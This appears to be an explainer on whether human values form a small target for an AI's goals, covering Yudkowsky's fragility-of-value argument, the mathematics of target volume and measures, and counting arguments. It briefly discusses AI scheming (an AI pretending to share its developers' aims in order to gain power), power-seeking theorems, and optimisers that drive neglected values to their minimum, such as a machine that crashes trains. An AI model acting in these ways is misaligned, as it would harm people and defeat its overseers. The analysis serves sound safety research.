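# How the number of independent human values affects the size of the target an AI's goals must hit

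## The claim that human values are a small target

Some researchers expect companies to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI systems that vastly exceed human intelligence, and expect the first such system to cause human extinction. Part of their reasoning is that such a system would reshape the world to suit its goals, and only a tiny share of the goals it might end up with would leave people with a future worth having. They argue that human values have many separate parts and that an acceptable goal has to get all of them right, so the acceptable share shrinks exponentially as the number of parts grows.

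Critics reply that human values are not so separate. Someone who knows a few of a person's values can predict many of the others. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, may also represent and adjust values through a small number of internal directions. If so, far fewer things have to go right independently, and the target is larger than it seemed. The dispute is therefore partly about the dimension of human values, a phrase people use for at least four different numbers.

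### The argument in steps

Writers who rely on the argument seldom set it out in full. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Human values have many parts.
2. The parts do not reduce to one another, so getting some of them right does not bring the rest along.
3. A goal that lacks even one crucial part is unacceptable.
4. Nothing in the way people build AI systems reliably steers the resulting goal into the acceptable region.
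5. So an AI system is very unlikely to end up with an acceptable goal.

The first three premises describe the target, and the fourth describes the aim. Proponents argue that intelligence does not make up for poor aim, because a system can be arbitrarily capable and still pursue almost any goal. They call this the orthogonality thesis, and their usual example is a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe.

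### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made most of the argument that human values are a small target by December 2007. His blog post *Fake Utility Functions* argued against people who thought they had found the one simple principle that would make a superintelligence safe. (A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.) A human brain, he wrote, implements "a thousand shards of desire". A parent's love for a child and a child's love for a parent are separate shards, and people derive neither from the other or from some deeper value. Leaving out even a single shard when building a superintelligence could be catastrophic. His example was a machine whose goals for people include everything they want for themselves except control over their own lives.

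In January 2009 Yudkowsky gave the third premise its usual name in *Value is Fragile*. He imagined a mind that has nearly all human values but no boredom, and so replays one highly optimised experience forever. He thought that more than one kind of loss would be fatal, but not every kind. The essay also states the fourth premise, that human values "do not emerge in all possible minds", so a future that nobody steers towards them will not contain what humans value. In the discussion under the essay, a reply apparently by Yudkowsky compared hoping for a good outcome to holding a randomly chosen lottery ticket: "big space, small target, poor aim".

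*Complexity of value*, a wiki article on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, separates two theses. The complexity thesis is that human values can't be summed up in a few simple rules. The fragility thesis is that losing even a small part of the rules that make up our values can ruin the result, just as dialling nine digits of a friend's ten-digit phone number correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. The article concludes that a "random AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is highly unlikely to maximise human values.

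The fullest statement of the claim is Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article that Yudkowsky and others last revised in 2016. For the first premise, they borrow the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fair distribution, freedom, novelty and a good reputation. Frankena did not compile it with machines in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* also includes the list, and remarks that almost any philosopher who has asked what is good in itself will find their answer on it.

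A long list of values does not by itself establish the second premise, since one item might be the only reason the others matter. Perhaps freedom matters only because free people are happier. The Arbital editors reply that a happiness-maximiser with little power might well give people a little freedom, because that makes them a little happier. A.powerful one would most prefer a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom anywhere. Happiness and freedom often go together in ordinary life, but they stop doing so when something optimises hard for one of them.

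The same editors contrast values with the search for truth. Finding things out has a simple core, roughly "prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence", which is why brains that evolved to find fruit trees could later work out the orbits of planets. They argue that values have no such core and explicitly claim that values contain many independent "gears", so a system that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth.

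Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to general readers in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier wrote that roughly the first two thirds of the book retell a story already told on blogs and mailing lists, mostly between 2005 and 2008. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists three explicit premises in the book. The small-target claim supports the second, that a superintelligent AI will almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.

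In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that alignment (the fit between an AI system's goals and what people want) is "a single spectrum with one dimension of variance". They argue that a system that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it can have many different reasons for acting that way. They return to the future without novelty as a thought experiment, but say they do not expect that particular outcome.

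*If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, another page of the supplement, responds to the objection that today's systems learn from human writing. It grants that this makes human concepts more salient to an AI system, but compares the gain to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typing errors corrected, instead of the whole play. The monkeys' success becomes astronomically more likely but is still astronomically unlikely.

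*IABIED Book Review*, posted on LessWrong, reduces the book's case on this point to two claims, that the target is tiny and that training is imprecise. It illustrates the first with an image familiar from creationist writing, in which randomly shuffled metal parts fail to form a Boeing 747. *Against Muddling Through*, a series of posts responding to the debate, argues in one post that good is a smaller target than smart and in the next that goodness is harder to achieve than competence, and a reader could accept the first claim while rejecting the second.

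### The vocabulary, with bread as the example

A bread recipe can be written as a handful of numbers: the grams of flour, water, salt and yeast, the oven temperature, and the baking time. Each possible combination of these numbers is one point in a space of recipes. Similarly, an AI system's *goal space* is the set of all goals it might end up with, described by coordinates such as the weight a goal gives to freedom or novelty.

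The claim that most combinations of numbers make something inedible has a definite meaning only relative to a *measure*, a rule that assigns a weight to each region of the space. Edible bread is rare under a *uniform measure*, which gives equal weight to regions of equal size, as when every number is picked blindly from a wide range. It is close to certain under a measure based on opening a cookbook at a random page of the bread chapter. The *target volume* is the acceptable share of the space under the stated measure. Readers raised this objection in the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2009 essay. One wrote that his talk of the "vast majority" of possible agents needed an appropriate measure. Another thought the central claim was not properly defined until someone specified how to enumerate the possible goals.

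A *value dimension* is a coordinate of a goal that can be wrong while the others are right. Salt is a *dimension* of a recipe in the same sense, because a baker can get the salt wrong and the oven temperature right. *Tolerance* is how far off a dimension can be before the result is unacceptable. In a recipe that needs ten grams of salt, twelve grams is within tolerance, but sixty is not.

The second premise can hide *correlation*. In any cookbook, the amounts of flour and water rise and fall together, so anyone who knows how much flour a recipe uses can guess the water fairly well. Yet water is not a kind of flour and cannot replace it, so neither reduces to the other. Frankena's list and the argument about happiness and freedom support irreducibility, but the exponential shrinkage depends on a stronger condition, *independent constraints*, under which knowing that a goal meets one requirement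 doesn't help predict whether it meets the others. The *effective dimension* of a set of correlated dimensions is the number of independent ones that would behave the same way.

*Principal component analysis* is a standard way to look for such a number in data. For example, a table might have a row for each of a thousand recipes and a column for each of twenty ingredients. The method finds the weighted combination of columns along which the recipes differ most, then the combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible, and so on. The first component might be the size of the batch, and the second its richness, since butter, eggs and sugar tend to go up together. If two or three components account for nearly all the differences, the table is low-dimensional despite its twenty columns.

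*Fine-tuning* concerns language models directly. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of a model that can already do a great deal. An experienced baker who joins a new bakery has little to learn before she can make the house loaf, but only because she already knows how to bake.

### Four questions behind one word

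"How many dimensions do values have?" can mean "How many things matter?", counting everything that would spoil the result if it went wrong. Frankena's list is an attempt at such a count, and the total depends on how finely one divides the values, since love, friendship and cooperation could be one entry or three.

It can also be a question about **how many ways people or models vary**, which researchers study by applying principal component analysis to questionnaires. The two counts can differ greatly. No cookbook recipe calls for arsenic, so a table of a thousand recipes contains no variation in arsenic, and no component will reflect it. Leaving out the arsenic still matters more than getting the salt right. Similarly, a value that everybody shares adds nothing to the differences between people, however much would be lost without it.

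Engineers may count how few parameters they need to adjust to change a model's behaviour. One oven dial changes a loaf's crust, colour and crumb together, but the baker still has to get all three right, and a setting that suits the crust may leave the middle raw.

The last sense is **how many bits it takes to specify the target**. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and under a given measure, each halving of the target's volume adds one bit. The total, called the *description length*, depends heavily on what the recipient already has. Ten bits are enough to pick out a recipe's page in a 1,024-page cookbook, but writing out the recipe for someone who doesn't own the book takes thousands.

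The Arbital editors mean the longer kind. They define complexity of value for an AI system that must do the right thing "without further looking at humans", and they set aside what they call meta solutions, such as a system that learns values by observing people or asking them. They expect a long description because hardly any string of 1,000 bytes can be compressed even to 990, whatever the method.

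### Which premises depend on the number

The reply from correlation is compatible with premise 1, since people may care about hundreds of things. It is an objection to premise 2, read as a claim about independence, and it therefore affects how small a probability "very unlikely" stands for in the conclusion. A low effective dimension would make the target larger, by an amount that depends on the measure and the tolerance.

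Premise 3 can be true or false independently of the other premises. It concerns what happens when a goal misses on one dimension, however many dimensions there are. A target with five dimensions and almost no tolerance for error on each can be smaller than one with fifty dimensions and a generous tolerance.

Premise 4 is also separate, as the phone number example shows. Ten digits allow ten billion combinations, and one wrong digit is enough to miss the intended person, yet people routinely reach their friends because they don't dial at random. Conversely, people who set a two-position switch by tossing a coin will get it wrong half the time. The third and fourth senses of "dimension" are partly relevant to this premise, because steering takes less work if a few parameters move a model's values, or if a few bits pick out the right values from what it has already learned. Whether developers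 will do that work correctly, and whether the result will last as systems grow more capable, are further questions.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction in a note to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider a system that aims at whatever humans are trying to achieve, with no list of values written into it. They concede that this design would avoid the difficulty that human preferences are numerous and hard to weigh against each other, but they think it would avoid only that difficulty. Developers would still have to make the system adopt the goal they intended, which Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods cannot do.

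## How acceptable volume shrinks as independent values are added

Suppose there are n values, and a randomly chosen goal has probability p of getting each one acceptably right, regardless of how it does on the others. If p is 0.5, half of all goals get freedom right, and half of those also get novelty right, which leaves a quarter. Each additional value halves the share again. In general, the share of goals that get all n values right is pⁿ.

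Shares this small are awkward to compare, so people often convert them to bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the share. Getting n values right then takes n × log₂(1/p) bits. A value with p = 0.5 adds one bit, a value with p = 0.1 adds about 3.3, and a value with p = 0.9 adds only 0.15. Yudkowsky proposed the same count as a general way to quantify optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He adds up the measure of every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the measure of the whole space, and takes the logarithm of the reciprocal.

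| Chance p of getting one value right | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 1.7 (0.8 bits) | 1 in 2.9 (1.5 bits) | 1 in 8.2 (3 bits) | 1 in 38,000 (15 bits) |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 (5 bits) | 1 in 1,024 (10 bits) | 1 in a million (20 bits) | 1 in 10³⁰ (100 bits) |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 (17 bits) | 1 in 10¹⁰ (33 bits) | 1 in 10²⁰ (66 bits) | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ (332 bits) |

Five strict values (p = 0.1) require more bits than a hundred lenient ones (p = 0.9). When p differs between values, the probabilities still multiply and the bits still add. If a random goal has a 0.99 chance of getting each of 90 values right and a 0.5 chance for each of another ten, getting all 100 right requires 11.3 bits, ten of which come from the ten harder values.

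Bits measure how small a target is, not how hard it is to hit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that his figure left out the number of trials and mostly reflected the size of the problem space.

### A ball inside a cube

The formula sets a separate threshold for each value. An alternative is to limit a goal's combined error across all values. If the error on each value runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is exactly right, goal space is an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 2. If a goal is acceptable when the squares of its errors add up to no more than 1, the acceptable goals form a ball of radius 1 around the perfect goal. Under a uniform measure, the target volume is the ball's share of the cube.

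With two values, the ball is a disc that fills 79% of a square. With three, it fills 52% of a cube. Brian Hayes extends these figures to higher dimensions in *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* (American Scientist, 2011), using the rule that going from n − 2 to n dimensions multiplies the volume of this ball by 2π/n. The cube's volume is multiplied by 4, so the ball's share changes by a factor of π/(2n). This factor shrinks as n grows, so the share eventually falls faster than pⁿ for any fixed p > 0. The ball fills 0.25% of the cube at n = 10, 0.0000025% at n = 20 (about one part in 40 million), and less than 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of it at n = 100.

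The ball touches every face of the cube in any number of dimensions, so a goal that is perfect on 99 values and as wrong as it can be on the hundredth still just passes. This rule is far more forgiving of a single failure than the fragility thesis, but the target still shrinks toward nothing as values are added. Hayes attributes this to the corners, which the ball does not reach. A 100-dimensional cube has 200 faces but 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

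The acceptable fraction of goals also shrinks because squared errors add up across values while the limit on their total stays at 1. A random number between −1 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so the squared errors of a random goal with n values add up to about n/3. A typical goal is right at the limit when n = 3, but its total is nearly 7 when n = 20. Random goals in this space mostly fail by being moderately wrong about many values rather than extremely wrong about one.

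### Goals as directions

Doubling every weight in a goal doesn't change which outcome it ranks highest, so only the ratios between the weights matter. Each goal therefore corresponds to a direction, or equivalently to a point on the surface of a sphere in n dimensions. If acceptable goals must lie within some angle φ of the right direction, they form a cap on that surface, like the area around the North Pole.

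Litvak, Sonnleitner and Szczepanski (2025) collect bounds on the size of such caps in *Minimal dispersion on the sphere*. In our notation, for any angle φ below 90° and n ≥ 3 values, the cap's share of the sphere is at most ½ × (sin φ)ⁿ⁻¹ and at least (sin φ)ⁿ⁻¹ / √(2πn). The exponent is n − 1 because the cap is about as wide as an (n − 1)-dimensional disc of radius sin φ, whose volume is proportional to the (n − 1)th power of its radius.

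At 30° the sine is one half, so the upper bound becomes 2⁻ⁿ. Specifying a goal to within 30° of the right direction therefore takes at least one bit per value, the same as in the coin-toss row of the table. For 100 values, it takes between 100 and 104 bits according to the two bounds. With a looser limit of 60°, at most 14% of directions qualify at n = 10, 3% at n = 20 and about one in three million at n = 100.

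If two goals are used to score many outcomes that vary equally and independently on every value, the correlation between the two sets of scores is the cosine of the angle between the goals. The correlation is 0.87 at 30° and 0.5 at 60°.

### Independence comes with the measure

The formula explicitly assumes that human values are independent. Choosing a uniform measure on the cube makes the same assumption, because drawing a point uniformly from a cube is equivalent to drawing each coordinate independently. The cube therefore provides no evidence that human values are independent.

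If the values are not independent, p and n alone do not determine the share of goals that get every value right. With five values and p = 0.9, that share can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, compared with 59% under independence. It is 90% if the values are always all right or all wrong together, and 50% if no goal gets more than one wrong. Correlation is usually cited as a reason to think the target is larger than pⁿ, but it can also make the target smaller if the values compete, so that getting one right makes it harder to get another right.

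### Splitting one value into ten

The formula also needs a fixed list of values, and people can lengthen or shorten a list at will. Suppose friendship is a single entry that a random goal gets right half the time, and someone replaces it with ten entries: friendship among people born in the 1920s, friendship among people born in the 1930s, and so on. A goal that gets one of these right will nearly always get the others right. If each of the other nine is right 99% of the time when the first is right, the probability that all ten are right is 0.5 × 0.99⁹, or about 46%.

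Making the list ten times as long has increased the true constraint only from 1 bit to 1.13 bits, whereas putting n = 10 and p = 0.5 into the formula would give 10 bits, or one in 1,024. Splitting a value adds a constraint only to the extent that a goal can get one part right and another wrong. The dispute over the Arbital editors' "gears" is largely about how often that happens.

One can just as easily merge the whole list into the single entry "a good future", observe that a goal either leads to one or doesn't, and assign even odds. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, raise this dependence on how one divides the possibilities as an objection to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes get equal probability when nobody has a reason to favour one of them. They are replying to a related argument that training will probably produce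 a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims in order to gain power later, because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour.

### Whether tolerance stays fixed

All of these calculations hold the standard for an acceptable goal fixed as n grows. Relaxing the standard as values are added can completely cancel the shrinkage in the formula. A hundred values with p = 0.99 leave 37% of goals acceptable, and so do a thousand with p = 0.999. Letting p rise this way is reasonable if people are adding finer points, each harder to get badly wrong than the last, but not if losing each added value would be as serious as losing novelty in Yudkowsky's 2009 essay.

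If the total error allowed in the cube grows in proportion to n, the limit applies to the average squared error instead of the total. With a limit of 0.25, about 0.2% of goals pass at n = 100, and the share keeps falling exponentially as n grows. With a limit of 0.4, about 99% pass, and the share rises towards 100%. The change happens at 1/3, the average squared error of a random goal, so most goals pass only if the limit allows at least that much error.

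Similarly, Litvak and colleagues show that a cap on the sphere keeps a constant share of all directions as values are added if its angle widens towards 90° at the right rate. To hold about 16% of directions, the angle has to be about 84° for a hundred values and more than 89° for ten thousand. A goal 84° away from the right one has a correlation of only 0.1 with it. Keeping the target large this way therefore means accepting goals that have almost nothing to do with human values, which supports the small-target argument.

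### Stretching a coordinate

Choosing the measure is a more serious difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates it with an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want the probability that a cube's side is no longer than half a foot. If side lengths are uniformly distributed, the probability is 1/2. If face areas are uniformly distributed, it is 1/4, because such a cube has a face of at most a quarter of a square foot. If volumes are uniformly distributed, it is 1/8. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer any of these answers.

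The acceptable share of goals also depends on the coordinate used to describe them. Suppose that the weight a goal gives to freedom runs from 0 to 1, and any weight of 0.5 or more is acceptable. If goals are spread uniformly over the weight, half of them pass. If they are spread uniformly over the square of the weight, the threshold becomes 0.25 and three quarters pass. With the cube, seven eighths pass. For twenty such values, the acceptable share is one in a million using the weights themselves, 0.3% using their squares and 7% using their cubes, although the same goals count as acceptable in each case. With a coordinate that stretches the acceptable range over 99.9% of the line, 98% of goals pass on all twenty values.

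As long as each value's p stays fixed and below 1, the share still shrinks exponentially under all of these measures, but at different rates. At n = 20, the share is 7% under one measure and one in a million under another, so anyone who quotes a target volume also has to state the measure.

The sphere has the same problem. If the units of friendship are changed so that each step is half as large, each goal gives half as much weight to a step, which tilts directions away from the friendship axis and changes the angles between them. A uniform measure on the sphere also gives equal area to goals that treat friendship as bad and goals that treat it as good. Getting the signs of all n weights right therefore takes n bits alone, but no bits under a measure that rules out negative weights.

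Physics offers a precedent for settling such questions by experiment. When two particles are distributed over two states, the probability that both are in the same state depends on the kind of particle. If they are distinguishable, there are four equally likely arrangements and the probability is 1/2. Photons behave as if there were only three equally likely arrangements, so the probability is 2/3. Electrons never share a state, so it is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody could have worked out in advance which count applies to which particles, and that the count for distinguishable particles applies to no known particle.

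### Proposals for the right measure

Several people have proposed ways to choose the right measure. The physicist E. T. Jaynes suggested listing the ways of redescribing a problem that leave it essentially the same, then requiring the probabilities to be the same under all of them. This works when a problem has enough symmetry to single out one answer. To apply it to goals, someone would first have to argue that squaring a weight, or exchanging friendship for paperclips, does or does not leave the problem essentially the same, which is close to the original question of which measure is right.

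The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply indifference only to the variables that explain the others. If side length determines how the factory works, he would spread probability evenly over side length and derive the areas from it. Belrose and Pope do not accept this rule, but they argue that an AI system's goals would not qualify under it anyway, because a goal is a pattern people read into behaviour, not its cause. Others think a capable system would contain a distinct component that holds its goal. Whether it makes sense to put a measure on goal space depends on which view is correct.

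A measure on a network's weights avoids this dispute, since the weights determine the network's behaviour. In a footnote to *Scheming AIs* (2023), the report Belrose and Pope were answering, Joe Carlsmith concedes that the space of goals is not well defined and seems to need "an actual measure" rather than a count. He adds that the possible settings of a network's weights could literally be counted, since a real computer can store only finitely many of them.

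*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) makes a similar measurement for real networks. It measures volume using the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting weights, usually a uniform or bell-shaped one, so the measure comes from existing practice. The method takes a trained network and estimates how much of that distribution lies in the surrounding region where networks behave nearly the same way. The result can be read as the chance of drawing such a network at random. The paper applies the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model, which shows that the volume of a behavioural target can be a definite, measurable quantity. However, engineers train language models instead of drawing weights at random until one works, so this chance is not the probability that training will produce such a network.

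A uniform measure can mislead badly, as shown by an example that Belrose and Pope take from work by Caballero and colleagues. A network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. If a function is drawn uniformly from all those that fit the 992 examples, each of its other answers is right with probability 1/19,999, independently of the rest. This is the pⁿ argument with n close to 100 million. The share of these functions that get even half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet trained networks do generalise to unseen problems.

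The example shows that we can't use a uniform measure over functions to predict what training produces. It is weaker evidence about values, because addition has a short, exact rule, and the Arbital editors deny that values have one. The unseen sums also resemble the practice sums, whereas the worry about superintelligence concerns situations unlike anything in training.

### The reply that every reasonable measure gives the same answer

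Defenders of the small-target argument can accept most of this and still reply that the choice of measure makes no practical difference, because most goals are bad under every reasonable measure. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* compares AI goals to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle whose answer depends on what "random" means. A commenter objected that friendly goals will have a tiny share of the space under almost any way of setting it up, unless someone builds in "very specific information". The post's author answered that this is "a counting argument about counting arguments".

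Suppose exactly one goal in a list of a million is acceptable, and probability is spread over the list in any way, however unevenly. If we shuffle which goal gets which probability, the acceptable goal's probability averages one millionth over all possible shuffles. At most one shuffle in 10,000 can give it more than 1%, since otherwise the average would be higher. So nearly all probability measures make the acceptable goal very unlikely. This holds without assuming that any of them is uniform.

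But the proof works for any item on any list, so it also shows that almost no measure favours networks that add correctly. It relies on treating all shuffles alike, including those that make a system trained on English prose most likely to care about the arrangement of pebbles. Anyone who knows how a system was trained has grounds to reject most of the shuffles.

Turner and others have proved more careful theorems of this type about a related claim, that AI systems tend to seek power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) considers a decision procedure whose choice depends on a setting, such as the utility function someone has given it. He takes any setting together with all its permuted variants, and proves that under certain conditions most of the variants lead to the larger of two sets of outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To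 Seek Power* (2022) gives a simple example in which the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and swapping 1 with any other number redirects the choice from option A to option B. The key condition is that the procedure can be redirected in this way, so the theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that picks A whatever the setting.

A comparable result about human values would take three steps. The first is to define a class of reasonable measures without making "gives human values a small share" part of the definition. The second is to prove that the acceptable share is small under every measure in the class. The third is to show that the distribution of goals that training produces belongs to the class.

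The proof in the middle is easy for some classes of measures. Suppose that no region of goal space gets more than K times its weight under a uniform measure. The target's share is then at most K times its uniform share. If the target takes 20 bits to specify under the uniform measure, its uniform share is about one in a million, so with a K of 1,000 its share stays below 0.1%. For the share to reach one half, K must be more than 500,000, which is 19 bits of concentration. This makes exact the commenter's remark that the specific information has to come from somewhere, since each bit of it can at most double the target's share.

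It is much harder to establish whether training belongs to such a class. A language model's training data contains far more than nineteen bits of information, much of it about what people want, but it is unclear whether training uses that information to concentrate goals on the acceptable region or somewhere else. *Counting arguments in ai safety* makes the same point with animals. Of all the possible genomes that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution repeatedly produces legs. The paper adds that nobody really knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably favours not killing people.

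The commenter also did not think the initial share determined much. Using purely illustrative numbers, they put the chance that a superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ if it is drawn at random, around 20% if it is built on a model already trained on a large body of data, and perhaps 50% with further training.

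## Whether a goal must satisfy every value

The formula pⁿ assumes that a goal is acceptable only if it gets every value right. Other ways of combining the results for each value can make the target much larger, or even smaller.

Suppose each goal gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of n values, based on how well the future it leads to satisfies that value. Suppose also that a random goal's scores are independent and spread evenly over that range, so they average 0.5. A goal could pass if every score reaches some bar, if the product of its scores does, or if their average does. The table gives the share of random goals that pass under each rule.

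| Number of values | Every score at least 0.5 | Product at least 0.5 | Average at least 0.6 | Average at least 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,300 | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 270 million | 14% | 86% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in 7 × 10²¹ | 6% | 94% |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁷⁴ | 1 in 4,000 | 99.97% |

As with the limit on average squared error in the cube, the effect of adding values under the average rule depends on whether the required average is above or below a typical goal's score, which here is 0.5. If the required average is 0.4, the share of goals that pass rises toward 1 as n grows. If it is 0.6, the share shrinks exponentially, and once n is large each further value multiplies it by about 0.94. If it is exactly 0.5, half of all goals pass whatever n is.

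Requiring a high average can be stricter than requiring a moderate score on every value. With ten values, only one goal in 3.6 million averages 0.9 or more, far fewer than the one in 1,024 that score at least 0.5 on every value.

The typical score depends on the measure. If a typical goal is like the paperclip maximiser's and scores near zero on almost everything, any reasonable threshold is above the mean and the target is tiny. If goals come from a training process whose results usually score fairly well on each value, adding more values makes success more certain.

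### Multiplying the scores

The product rule is the strictest of the three. For the product to reach 0.5, every score must be at least 0.5, and if there are a hundred equal scores, each must be at least 0.993.

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research group Forethought, uses the product rule as a simple model of how good the future might be. A future of happy, free people who are all clones of one another could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a diverse society of happy beings engineered as drones. With five independent factors that each average 0.5, the expected value of the future is only 1/32. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures in this model reach half that value, or 0.24.

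Forethought, however, sets a high threshold. It calls a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, and it defines value through gambles. A future falls below half if a coin toss between the best future and near-term extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. Someone who would keep the world of happy clones rather than take the coin toss must think that world is worth at least half as much as the best one. Yudkowsky's threshold is much lower, since he argues that an unsteered future would contain almost nothing of worth.

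His own rule sets a minimum for each critical value and a required average for the rest, because he thinks only some losses are fatal. If ten values out of a hundred must each reach 0.5 and the other ninety need only average 0.4, about one random goal in 1,024 passes. If all hundred had to reach 0.5, about one in 10³⁰ would pass. The exponent should therefore be the number of critical values, which may be far smaller than the number of things people care about.

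### A future that lacks only boredom

The argument that some values are critical rests mostly on examples. The best known is the mind without boredom in *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky also describes a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He also imagines a machine that makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them, though he is not sure such a machine is possible. Each example corresponds to setting one factor in the product rule to zero.

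Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without getting bored. Boredom is useful, but its usefulness justifies only limited exploration. An agent that wants the best outcome should try enough options to find a good one and then repeat it. Humans want novelty for its own sake because evolution turned a useful habit into an unconditional feeling, and other minds need not develop it.

This explains why a machine might lack boredom, but the claim that the resulting future would be worthless depends on a judgement that not everyone shares. A commenter under the essay rejected it outright. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith reports that some of his friends endorse futures of endlessly repeated bliss, or of happy people in experience machines. Another commenter compared values to the beams that hold up a tower. Removing one of four large beams does more damage than removing one of 25 small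 ones, so each value might be less critical when the list is longer.

The examples also remove a value completely. They say little about a mind that gets bored half as easily as we do.

### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model in which leaving a value out of an AI's goal can be disastrous, even if the values are simply added together.

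In the model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The designers give a machine an objective that covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The objective rises whenever any of those J attributes rises. The machine then increases the objective as far as the limits allow.

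Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the machine's objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the machine could lower it a little more, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. The machine would do this without any hostility to the omitted attribute, as long as it had a use for the resources.

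The lowest level might be tolerable, so the main theorem gives a condition for the loss to be unlimited. For any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising any incomplete objective eventually brings people's utility below any given level. If the condition fails, a machine can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while utility keeps returning to a fixed level. Diminishing returns are enough to meet the condition, provided that utility and resource costs both add up attribute by attribute and that the cost of another unit never shrinks towards zero.

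One example is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers can include any two attributes in the objective, but whichever pair they choose, optimisation eventually leaves total utility below its starting level.

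The table above treats a goal's scores as random draws, but a powerful optimiser does not leave a neglected value at a random level. This weakens the case that averaging scores across values makes the target easier to hit.

The harm from neglecting a value depends on how far that value can fall. If the recommendation system maximises the sum of two attributes and none can go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 on each of the two and nothing on the others. The total is 14.1, which is 29% below the best possible total of 20, with 5 on each attribute. If a hundred values each have scores between 0 and 1, ignoring one lowers the average by at most 0.01. The unlimited loss in the theorem requires a neglected value that can get bad enough to outweigh everything else. Human survival is an obvious candidate, since a future without people also lacks their friendships and freedom.

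### Objectives that respond to every value

Neth argued that this model considers only objectives that omit attributes altogether, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. A designer might instead give the machine a simplified objective that responds to every attribute. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which such objectives can also be catastrophic.

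Cross and colleagues' simplest result concerns a world with a finite number of possible states, each of which people rate from 0 to 1. Researchers deploy a machine only if its ratings differ from the human ones on no more than a set share of states. The machine's ratings are called catastrophic if, as its power to optimise grows without limit, the expected human rating falls to the lowest possible, whatever the method of optimisation and the starting point. When people rate no state as perfect, catastrophic ratings can pass the test as soon as it tolerates an error on a single state. If people rate some states as perfect and use at least three different ratings, the machine's ratings can be catastrophic only if they are wrong about all the perfect states and one more.

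In one example, a machine controls two railway switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. The machine's ratings match people's on three of the four settings, but it rates the crash 1, so it chooses that setting and crashes the trains.

The theorems prove that some of the ratings that pass are catastrophic, but they don't prove that such ratings are likely. Suppose the machine misjudges one of the four settings, picked at random, and gives it a random rating between 0 and 1. It prefers the crash only if it misjudges the crash and rates it above 0.9, which happens 2.5% of the time.

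The danger grows with the number of options, because an optimiser looks for the highest-rated one. Suppose a machine misjudges 1% of 10,000 states in the same random way. There is a 63% chance that it rates at least one of these 100 states above 0.99. That state outranks every correctly rated state that people rate below 0.99, and its true value could be anything.

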